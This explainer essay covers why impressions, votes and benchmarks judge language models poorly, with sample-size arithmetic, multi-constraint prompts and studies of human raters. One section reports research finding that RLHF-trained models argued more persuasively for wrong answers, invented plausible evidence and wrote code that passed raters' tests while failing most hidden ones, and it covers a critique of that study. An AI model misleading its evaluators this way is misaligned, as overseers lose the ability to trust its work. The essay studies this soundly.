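# Judging AI models by impression, and why long multi-part prompts are hard to test

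## How people judge AI models, and what is wrong with each way

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new versions of their models every few months, sometimes several in the same week. Users want to know whether each new model is better than the one they already have, but there is no agreed way to tell.

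Many people judge a new model by trying it out. For example, a user might keep five favourite prompts: a word puzzle, an awkward email to shorten, a small game to program, a birthday poem, and a question about a hobby the user knows well. On release day, the user types them in, reads the answers and tells colleagues whether the new model is better or worse than the last one. But the user has run each prompt only once, has not written down what a good answer would contain, and is comparing the new answers with a memory of the old ones.

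Professional reviewers do something similar in public. When OpenAI and Anthropic both released flagship models in September 2026, Amanda Caswell compared them in Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts* and wrote that the contest "wasn't even close". In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Kuber Mehta (2026) described how the same five demonstrations filled Mehta's social media feed in the first hour after OpenAI released GPT Astra. They included a copy of the game Minecraft made from a single prompt and a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

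### Impressions, votes and benchmarks

An impression is a judgement of a model's quality that someone forms by using the model or reading its answers, without a fixed scoring rule. Trying your own prompts on a model and judging the answers by your own criteria is called vibe-testing, or a vibe check. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had done this. Nearly all were technical people who answered a call on social media, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower. Most tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work. The researchers also reviewed 40 published comparisons of models and concluded that users personalize both what they test and how they judge the result. Two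 people can therefore read the same two correct answers to the same prompt and prefer different models without either being mistaken.

A pairwise comparison is easier for the judge, who reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The website Arena collects these judgements from the public. Peter Gostev explained in a talk at AI Engineer (2026) that a user submits a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the vote, and Arena can rank many models if it collects a large number of votes. But each vote is still an impression, because users don't follow a scoring rule.

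An evaluation is a procedure for measuring what a model does, with inputs and a scoring rule fixed in advance. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks are shared so that anyone can compare models on them. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several well-known older benchmarks. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that non-experts answer badly even with half an hour to search the internet. HumanEval tests whether a model can write working code from a description in English.

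A program can check answers like these, but no simple program can decide whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so benchmarks with open-ended tasks need some other judge. Often that is a rater, a person who judges model answers. A crowdworker is a rater without special expertise whom researchers hire online. To keep raters consistent, researchers may give them a rubric, a list of separate items to grade an answer against, such as whether the letter names the person who died. A model judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Itzhak and colleagues used model judges to compare pairs of answers, showing them each pair twice with the order swapped, in case they favoured whichever answer came first.

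### Why it takes months

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in his late 2025 essay *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that people can't use any of these methods to judge quickly whether a new model is good.

Goedecke thinks benchmarks lack the context of real work. Context means all the text a model has to work from, including documents and earlier conversation, and a real programming problem comes with an enormous amount of it. Test questions could be made from past problems, such as bugs already fixed in open-source software, whose code is public, but Goedecke argues that open-source work often differs from most programming and that any such collection covers a tiny part of the field. SWE-Bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, contained only Python problems, for example.

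AI companies also have an incentive to raise their benchmark scores. Goedecke writes that scores affect the stock prices of OpenAI and Anthropic (more accurately their valuations, since neither company was publicly traded at the time). He thinks it naive to assume that the companies don't try to raise them, whether by training on the test questions or on similar material. He is also fairly confident that no big company releases a model until it beats its competitors on some set of benchmarks. If that is right, good scores at launch tell readers very little, because every model has some. These problems apply to scores that companies choose and publish themselves. An outsider who keeps a test secret largely avoids them, but still has to deal with the missing context.

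Quick impressions are no better. Trick questions were useful while models still failed easy ones, such as where a ball is after someone puts it in a box and the box in a pocket. Once models could answer those, users had to invent trickier ones, and many strong models fail a particular puzzle of this kind for no clear reason. Users also judge models by the pictures they draw. Anyone can tell a bad drawing of a pelican on a bicycle from a decent one, but if one model gets the bird's feet onto the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, Goedecke sees no way to say which model is better. Mehta calls such prompts "demo-benchmarks" and adds that companies can prepare for them by the next release, so a famous one is subject to the same pressure as an official test. Goedecke is agnostic about judging a model by its general feel after using it for some time. People may be able to sense ability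 that way, but it also seems "very easy to fool yourself".

The remaining way to judge a model is to use it for real work. Goedecke often gives a model a task and does the same task in parallel. If the model fails, little is lost, and if it succeeds, it may catch something Goedecke missed. But someone who has not worked on the problem cannot tell whether the model's solution is good, so every trial takes time and effort, which are wasted if the model is weak. Goedecke took about three months to come round to GPT-5, which was poorly received at first, and expects models to become harder to judge once they are more capable than the person judging them.

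Even real work can fail to reveal a difference between two models. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Simon Willison (2025) described two days of programming with a preview of Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on a new version of a software library and changed 39 files. When the preview expired, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He still thought the new model was excellent, but could not say with confidence that the work had shown a meaningful difference between the two. Both models could probably do most of the tasks, in which case more careful judging would not have helped much. Willison suggests saving tasks that current models fail and trying them on later ones.

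Using a model can still help people judge it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal benchmark scores. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how researchers test the strongest models, those scores gave no basis for choosing between the two, and people found the differences that mattered, such as behaviour over long tasks, by using both. Goedecke also trusts use when there is enough of it. It remains unclear how short and casual a trial can be and still give a meaningful result.

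### Criteria that follow the results

Samuel Lampa (2026) argues in *We need more science in the judgment of AI* that people who set no criteria before a test adapt their expectations to whatever comes out. A longer trial would not fix this. If the birthday poem has weak rhymes and one good joke, the user may decide that the model has a sense of humour. Had the rhymes been perfect and the joke missing, the user might have praised its skill with verse instead, so almost any poem could have passed.

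Lampa likens this to two bad scientific habits, HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) and p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant). Lampa grants that loose exploration is a fine way to come up with hypotheses, but thinks a separate test must follow, with criteria set before anyone collects data.

Lampa also points out that the results that excite people most on social media are often small games that a model programmed in one attempt, and that the internet is full of code for such games. Success may therefore show more about how much of that code was in the training data than about the model's ability to produce anything new.

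Lampa relies on posts Lampa has seen and does not count how often this happens. The argument also does not fully support the conclusion that impressions lead to hype, because criteria that users can change after reading an answer can hurt a model too. A user who expects to be disappointed will focus on the weak rhymes. The objection still allows personal criteria of the sort that Itzhak and colleagues describe. A novelist may care only about dialogue, for example, if the novelist decides that before reading the answers.

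### Prompts with many parts

Favourite prompts tend to be short and ask for one thing. A multi-part prompt is one request that contains several tasks, usually with many instructions and a lot of supplied material.

Suppose a museum's press officer, preparing an exhibition, gives an AI model the curator's notes, a spreadsheet of loans, a dozen loan agreements and a nine-page style guide. The officer asks for a press release of at most 300 words, captions for the ten main objects, a table of lenders, and a list of any dates on which the documents disagree. The style guide requires captions under 40 words, British spelling, lenders' names exactly as they appear in the agreements, and a tone that is warm without gushing. Each requirement that the answer must meet is a constraint, so ten captions with four rules each already make forty constraints.

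It is hard to say how common such requests have become. *State of AI* (2026) studied billions of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models. It found that the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to more than 6,000, with the growth concentrated in programming. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), the median input stayed broadly stable over the year, in the thousands of tokens, although newer users typically sent longer prompts than earlier ones had. Requests that run to pages of text are therefore ordinary in both studies. But a long prompt may contain a single question about one large file, and the OpenRouter researchers had only metadata, not the prompts themselves.

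Someone who judges the museum answer by impression will mostly be judging the press release, because that is the part people enjoy reading. They will notice a lender's misspelt name only if they have the loan agreement open, and nothing in the answer will show that the model overlooked a conflict between dates. Checking one answer fully might take an hour, and comparing two models might take two. If one model has left out a lender and the other has written 340 words, the officer must then decide which fault is worse and, on Lampa's account, will probably favour the answer that already appealed more.

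A fixed test avoids that last problem but has others. Someone has to find every conflict of dates in the documents before anyone can grade the model's list. A program can count the words in a caption but can't judge whether the tone is gushing, so the test needs more than one grading method and a rule for combining the results. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with many constraints, uses programs to check explicit format requirements and a model judge to grade open-ended instructions against a rubric. The paper criticizes existing benchmarks for consisting mostly of single exchanges with one or two constraints, when real requests often include several at once, mix the two kinds and spread them over a conversation. The benchmark includes a task only if a strong model can satisfy every constraint in it, which removes impossible requests and presumably also some possible ones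 that were too hard for that model.

The material supplied with a prompt also makes testing difficult. Many long-context tests examine whether a model can find and use information in a very long input. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, focuses on material that is messy and fragmented but not necessarily very long, like the museum's papers. It also notes that benchmarks of whole tasks usually combine many abilities. A low score on the museum prompt would not show whether the model had misread the spreadsheet, lost track of the style guide or written badly. A good score might not carry over to a law firm with different documents and a different house style. And if the museum published its papers so that others could repeat the test, companies could train their models on them.

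There are two separate claims in these arguments. The first is that impressions are unreliable, which could mean that they are biased, for example towards fluent or friendly answers, or that they vary so much that five other prompts would have reversed the verdict. The second is that existing tests do not measure well how models follow multi-part prompts, so a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how many of the press officer's constraints it will meet. Either claim could be true without the other, so showing that impressions mislead does not show that any benchmark would have served the press officer better.

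## What calculation shows about small samples and many requirements

Calculation can partly show whether five other prompts would have reversed a verdict. Suppose one model succeeds on 80% of the prompts a user might give it and another on 70%. Suppose also that the user has no favourite and always recognises a success, which makes the task easier than it is for real users.

The user picks ten prompts at random for each model. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of all prompts, its chance of succeeding on exactly $k$ out of $n$ is

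$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Adding up the probabilities of the possible pairs of scores shows that the weaker model scores higher in 22% of trials and ties in 18%, so the better model fails to score higher in about four trials out of ten. With five prompts, the better model scores higher only half the time.

### How many prompts are enough

Researchers usually set two conditions for a test. If the models are equally good, the test should report a difference at most 5% of the time (the 5% level). If they really do differ by some stated amount, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time (80% power). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts this takes. When each model gets its own random prompts and answers each one once, it comes to

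$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a score that is either 0 or 1, which measures how much the score varies from prompt to prompt. For 80% against 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 prompts per model. For 80% against 75%, it gives about 1,090, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

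This standard is demanding for someone who has to pick one of the models anyway. If the gap is ten points, the better model comes out ahead about 94% of the time with 100 prompts per model, which may be good enough. But the user doesn't know the gap in advance, and if it were two points, meeting the standard would take about 6,500 prompts by the same formula.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because neither model can get a harder set. Suppose that out of 100 shared prompts both models succeed on 65, both fail on 15, only the better one succeeds on 15 and only the weaker one on 5. The success rates are still 80% and 70%, but the variance of the difference between the two scores falls from 0.37 to 0.19, and about 150 prompts are enough. Only the 20 prompts on which the models differ help to rank them. McNemar's test, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026)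 includes in a software library for comparing models, checks whether a split like 15 to 5 is more uneven than coin flips would produce. This split barely passes, since coin flips would produce one at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

That example assumes a certain overlap in which prompts the two models fail. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to $p(1-p)$ for one of them, which here means between 0.16 and 0.21. Roughly halving the number of prompts needed is therefore realistic, at least for questions with right and wrong answers, the only kind Wang studied. Using the same prompts for both models helps less when there are only ten, because although the weaker model wins 12% of the time instead of 22%, ties rise to 24%.

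Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so asking several times and averaging the scores removes some of the noise. On the 164 coding problems of HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest significant gap between two models at 11 points if they answer different questions, 8 if they answer the same ones, and 2 to 4 if they answer the same ones and their scores are averaged over repeated attempts. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of prompts, so a test with five prompts is still a small sample even if each is asked a hundred times.

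Even very large tests can't always separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for making 36 comparisons at once, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were small enough to be chance. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so a question-by-question comparison might have separated some of these pairs.

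The usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small samples. It gives a score of $p$ on $n$ prompts an error bar of plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a model that succeeds on ten prompts out of ten gets an error bar of zero width, as if it could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that these error bars are usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. One alternative it recommends, the Wilson interval, runs from 72% to 100% for a perfect score on ten prompts, so the model could still fail one prompt in four. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

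### Fifty constraints are not fifty prompts

A multi-part prompt might seem to get around the shortage, because a single answer to a prompt with 50 constraints produces 50 results. Ten such prompts would produce 500. But results from the same prompt tend to go right or wrong together, and the more they do so, the less each one adds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same prompt (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then $N$ results in groups of $m$ are worth about

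$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with maths problems that share a template and differ only in details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten templates and ten variants of each, the spread was 9.2 points.

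The correlation was about 0.74 for Qiu's maths variants and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. The 500 results would give as much information as about 13 independent results at the higher correlation, or 178 at the lower one. The correlation between constraints in a museum's press release could be anywhere in that range, and a tester who counts all 500 results as separate evidence will be far too confident.

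### Meeting every constraint

Now suppose that a model meets each of 50 constraints 98% of the time. If the constraints are independent, so that missing one doesn't change the chance of missing another, the chance of meeting all of them is the product of the separate chances:

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The average answer misses only one constraint, yet almost two thirds of answers miss at least one. The same rule gives the chance of getting everything right for other rates and other numbers of items:

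| Success rate on each item | 10 items | 30 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Raising the success rate on each constraint from 98% to 99% increases the share of answers that meet every constraint from 36% to 61%, though a user would hardly notice the change on any one constraint.

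Independence is a strong assumption, and *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on combining unreliable steps, gives limits that hold without it. The chance of complete success is at most the success rate of the least reliable step, and at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. For 50 constraints that are each met 98% of the time, the chance of meeting all of them can be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is 98% if the same 2% of answers miss every constraint, perhaps because the model ignored the style guide in those answers, and 0% if every answer misses exactly one constraint, with the misses spread evenly across all 50.

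*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the true chance of meeting two constraints is the product of their separate chances plus the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to succeed or fail together. A model that counts words badly will probably break the 40-word limit in several captions at once, so the product is too low. Differences between prompts have the same effect. If a model meets each constraint 100% of the time on easy prompts and 96% on hard ones, and half the prompts are easy, the overall rate for each constraint is still 98%, but 56% of answers meet every constraint instead of the 36% the product gives. Meeting one constraint can also make another harder to meet. A press release that names every lender has fewer words left for everything else, so the product may be too high.

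Measurements so far suggest that multiplying the success rates for individual constraints gives roughly the right chance of meeting them all. Every model tested on *ComplexIF* did better than this product, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures were nearly independent with up to 12 constraints. Both results come from prompts with far fewer than fifty constraints.

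The calculation is also valid only if the 98% rate applies to each constraint separately. A model that always meets 49 constraints and never meets the fiftieth has the same average, but it never produces an answer that meets all 50.

### Two scoring rules, two winners

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A meets 48 of 50 constraints every time, while model B meets all 50 half the time and 40 the other half. A has the higher average share of constraints met, 96% to 90%, but B has the higher share of answers that meet every constraint, 50% to 0%.

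Which model is better depends on how the answer will be used. If the press officer reads everything through and can repair two faults in a few minutes, A is the better choice, especially if the faults are always the same two. If a single wrong name means reprinting the captions and nobody will repair the text, A is useless and B is right half the time. The officer could also ask B again until it gives a complete answer, which would take two attempts on average, but would have to check each attempt in full. Lowering the pass mark from 50 constraints to 45 also changes the winner, because A then passes every time and B still passes only half the time. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore make either model win, which is Lampa's complaint about shifting criteria.

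The choice of measure can also change how real models rank. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, ranked 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. GPT-6 Sol in a program called Qwen Code came 17th by average score but 8th by the share of tasks it passed, with the pass mark at 85%. The two rankings mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order), so a difference this large seems unusual.

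### Mistakes in grading

All these figures assume perfect grading. A grader who is right on 95% of items, and whose mistakes are independent, marks all 30 items of a rubric correctly only about 21% of the time and makes an average of 1.5 mistakes per answer.

Grader errors distort an average score fairly little. If the grader wrongly passes 5% of missed items and wrongly fails 5% of met ones, a true rate of $p$ becomes $0.05+0.9p$, and a gap of 4 points between two models shrinks to 3.6. The same errors distort the share of answers graded complete much more. If one model's answers are always complete, and another's are complete half the time and otherwise miss one item out of 30, the grader will pass 21% of the first model's answers and 11% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 50 points to ten, and detecting it would take about 200 prompts per model.

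Being right on 95% of items may also mean little. If models meet 95% of the items, a grader who ticks every box without reading is right 95% of the time but never finds a fault. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and this grader would get 0. Model judges in *ComplexIF* agreed with each other on 94–96% of items, but their kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64.

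More prompts average out random mistakes but not a grader's bias, such as a liking for long answers when one model writes longer ones. A larger sample then only makes the tester surer of the wrong result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in data from Arena, where error bars that ignored the choice of model judge and the wording of its instructions contained the true value less often as the sample grew. Arawjo found that statistical tests on a model judge's raw scores too often report differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement, this risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a small sample of the answers, estimate the judge's bias from those grades and correct the result.

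### Which constraints get in each other's way

A tester who wants to know why a model fails has to consider combinations of constraints. Fifty constraints form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and in any pair one constraint could make the other harder to meet. They also form 19,600 groups of three.

A prompt with all 50 constraints contains every pair, but when the answer falls short, nobody can tell which pair was responsible. Smaller prompts make the cause easier to find, but the tester needs more of them. With ten constraints per prompt, each constraint appears with only nine others at a time. Pairing it with all 49 others therefore takes at least six prompts, and covering every pair takes at least 30. A set that size tests most pairs only once or twice, whereas telling a rate of 80% from one of 70% took hundreds of prompts. Even if the tester ran enough prompts to test every pair properly at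 the 5% significance level, about 61 pairs would appear to cause failures when none did.

Most pairs of requirements probably have little effect on each other. Vasileva measured 601 pairs, nearly all of them easy for a program to check, and in more than half the correlation between failures was close to zero. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found some strongly linked pairs, such as stating a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. The tester doesn't know beforehand which pairs matter, though two constraints on length will probably affect each other more than a length limit and British spelling will.

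### Judging a model abler than the judge

So far someone has always been able to tell a good answer from a bad one, though not perfectly. Goedecke doubts that people can do this once a model is more capable than they are. People easily notice when someone less capable fails to follow a point, but when someone more capable confuses them, they can't tell whether they are hearing a difficult point or nonsense.

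Goedecke compares this to chess without any objective measure of skill. A mediocre player would be impressed as chess programs went from laughably bad to winning every game, but would see no progress after that. Programs from the early 1980s would already have beaten Goedecke, and today's are far stronger.

To a chess player rated 1,200, a program rated 2,000 and one rated 3,500 would probably look the same after 50 games against each. Under the standard rating formula, the player can expect to score about 1% against the weaker program and less than one point in 500,000 games against the stronger one. Leaving draws aside, the player has a 61% chance of losing all 50 games to the weaker program.

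If Goedecke is right, people should see models improve quickly until they reach the judge's own level and then seem to stop, even if progress continues at the same rate. A feeling that progress has stalled is weak evidence that it has. But a real stall would feel the same, so the argument gives no reason to think progress is continuing either. Goedecke admits the explanation is underwhelming, given how easy it still is to find tasks that strong models fail. The limit applies to each subject separately, so a judge can be behind a model in mathematics and well ahead of it on the history of the museum.

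However, checking a result can be much easier than producing it. The chess example works only because it rules out the simplest check, which is to let the two programs play each other. Anyone who knows the rules can see which side is in checkmate. *ComplexIF* includes a request for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models never managed it, though a child could mark the answers. Wang argues that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object to a sample size of one, because the chance of solving it by luck is close to zero.

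The reply is good wherever such a check exists, but it fails in several common situations. If two models both fix a bug and pass every test, the check can't rank them, and deciding which fix will be easier to maintain in two years takes the kind of judgement Goedecke doubts. Harder tasks may separate the models, as long as someone can still check the answers. Sometimes checking the work requires the same understanding as doing it, which is Goedecke's experience with programming.

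It also fails when the model leaves something out. The press officer can confirm each date conflict the model listed by looking at two documents, but can find a conflict the model missed only by comparing all the documents, which is the job the model was supposed to do.

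## Experiments on people who rate model answers

People who can't check a whole answer have to trust part of it, and the way the answer is written may affect how much they trust. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and comparing how people rate the versions.

### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected answers from several models to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten possible errors each answer contained. The errors were harmful content, bad grammar, acting as if the chatbot were a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions on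 format or length, irrelevant material, factual errors, distorting information from the request, and self-contradiction.

The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and distortions of the supplied material lowered it much less, although they would do the most harm in a museum's press release.

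The group with the list did not judge each error separately either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the facts in them were no worse than usual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first and that this opinion affects how they mark each item. If so, giving raters a list of items doesn't stop them from judging by impression.

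In the main experiment, a hidden instruction told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to sound cautious and unsure. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The three researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
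|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and in assertive answers they reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found. Complex language had no such effect on them. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for checking two answers, which at the median pay of just over £13 an hour works out to less than three minutes for both.

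The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters tended to mark refusals as irrelevant and badly formatted. The table leaves refusals out, so its cautious answers may come from easier requests. Those answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the instruction changed what the models said as well as how they said it.

The researchers' percentages also come from only about 60 answers for each instruction. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about 12 errors against 14, which could easily be chance, and the people counting the errors knew what the experiment was testing. The researchers combined the crowdworkers' marks by majority vote, so an error that only one of the four raters noticed did not count. The experiment supports only the conclusion that raters reported fewer errors in assertive answers, with no sign that those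 answers contained fewer.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

Raters' liking for confidence matters more because companies train models on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Training on such ratings could make a model sound surer without making it more accurate.

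In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small models and had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, with access to the story. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

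The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from Arena votes. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
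| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were rarely more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first kind of reward, readers misjudged the answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained models seem to have become better at what raters checked. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards it kept to one line of argument, and the quotations and figures it invented were more plausible. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but was laid out so clearly that its error was easy to find. Raters spent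 slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Even before training, people accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes. Readers could only look for passages that seemed relevant, as the museum's press officer would with a dozen loan agreements and a deadline.

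The claim about training has since drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the stories very short during training. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. Such training can hardly teach a model to be right, though it can teach it to sound right. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

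Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment that used Arena votes, with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall during training, so the missing text does not explain the whole original result. They did not repeat the other two experiments or ask people to judge the new model's answers. They report that Wen's team regards the limited information as part of the design, since real raters can't check long sources either.

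The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it has much less bearing on the finding about the raters. Whatever produced the wrong answers, raters in the reading task accepted about two thirds of them, more than before, even though the model was no better. A user who finds a new model more convincing than the last one could be making the same mistake.

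*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support for the link between training and misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers. On a benchmark of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (true but misleading statements). The experiment measured the language of the answers but not how often readers believed something false.

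### Padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

An instruction about tone can change an answer's content, as the cautious answers showed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to avoid this by rewriting finished answers. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature.

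The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features and collected three human judgements on each pair. Crowdworkers judged length, lists, jargon and flattery. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They also gave the pairs to four reward models and three model judges.

People disliked padding and jargon, choosing the longer version 34% of the time and the version with more jargon 21% of the time. Reward models chose them 60% and 48% of the time. Flattery made no clear difference to people, who chose the flattering version about half the time, but model judges chose it in 75–85% of cases. Reward models chose vague answers about 61% of the time, well above the human rate. People and reward models agreed most about lists, with both choosing the version with a list almost 90% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models'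 choices differed from the human majority's in 39% of cases, so a model judge with the same preferences is a poor substitute for a person.

These figures are rough. The 34% for length comes from 30 of the 89 pairs on which raters reached a clear verdict, and the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

These results also seem to contradict the earlier experiment, in which crowdworkers rated complex answers slightly higher and preferred longer ones until they became repetitive. The results probably differ because of what the extra words contained. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriting model to make an answer longer and change nothing else, so the long version was the short one with padding. A naturally longer answer may contain something useful. Raters also saw the two versions side by side, judged at most three pairs and had to justify each choice in writing,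 all of which makes padding easier to notice. Someone trying out one model has no shorter version of the answer to compare it with.

The reward models had learned from a large collection of human choices. In a sample of those choices, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time. The answers also differed in many other ways, so jargon may not explain the preference. The same problem is the main difficulty in measuring how much length and formatting affect public votes.

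### How the question changes the answer

Raters' judgments also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six methods at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. Five people scored texts from 1 to 5, five answered yes or no to whether each text met a criterion, five compared texts in pairs, and five picked the best and worst from sets of four. The other two methods were optional written comments and an interview, both used with all twenty people. The eight texts were answers from four models to one question about a page of the institute's intranet. The researchers had picked one good and one bad answer from each model's twenty attempts.

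GPT-4 came first and Mistral 7B last under all four scoring methods. Llama 2 ranked above Luminous Base under three methods, but below it when people compared texts in pairs. A different group of five people used each method, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Popp and colleagues say the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models.

GPT-4 did not write the raters' favourite text under any of the four methods, however. It won because both of its texts were decent, while each of the other models wrote one that people liked and one that they didn't. Luminous Base wrote the favourite under three of the methods, although it then ranked 31st on a benchmark that GPT-4 led. A user who saw only that text would have picked the one of the four models with the lowest benchmark score.

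The interviews suggest why different questions might produce different rankings. Comparing pairs took an hour on average, while scoring from 1 to 5 took 26 minutes, and some people got so tired of comparing that they began to skim. Nearly half of all participants had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", one of the two main criteria. Many were unsure whether to check a text against the source page or the question, so two people who gave the same score may have been judging different things.

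Giving raters a list of criteria also changes their overall judgements. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than raters who saw no list. This could help a museum that cares more about wrong names than charm, because asking about names first should make the overall score depend more on whether they are right.

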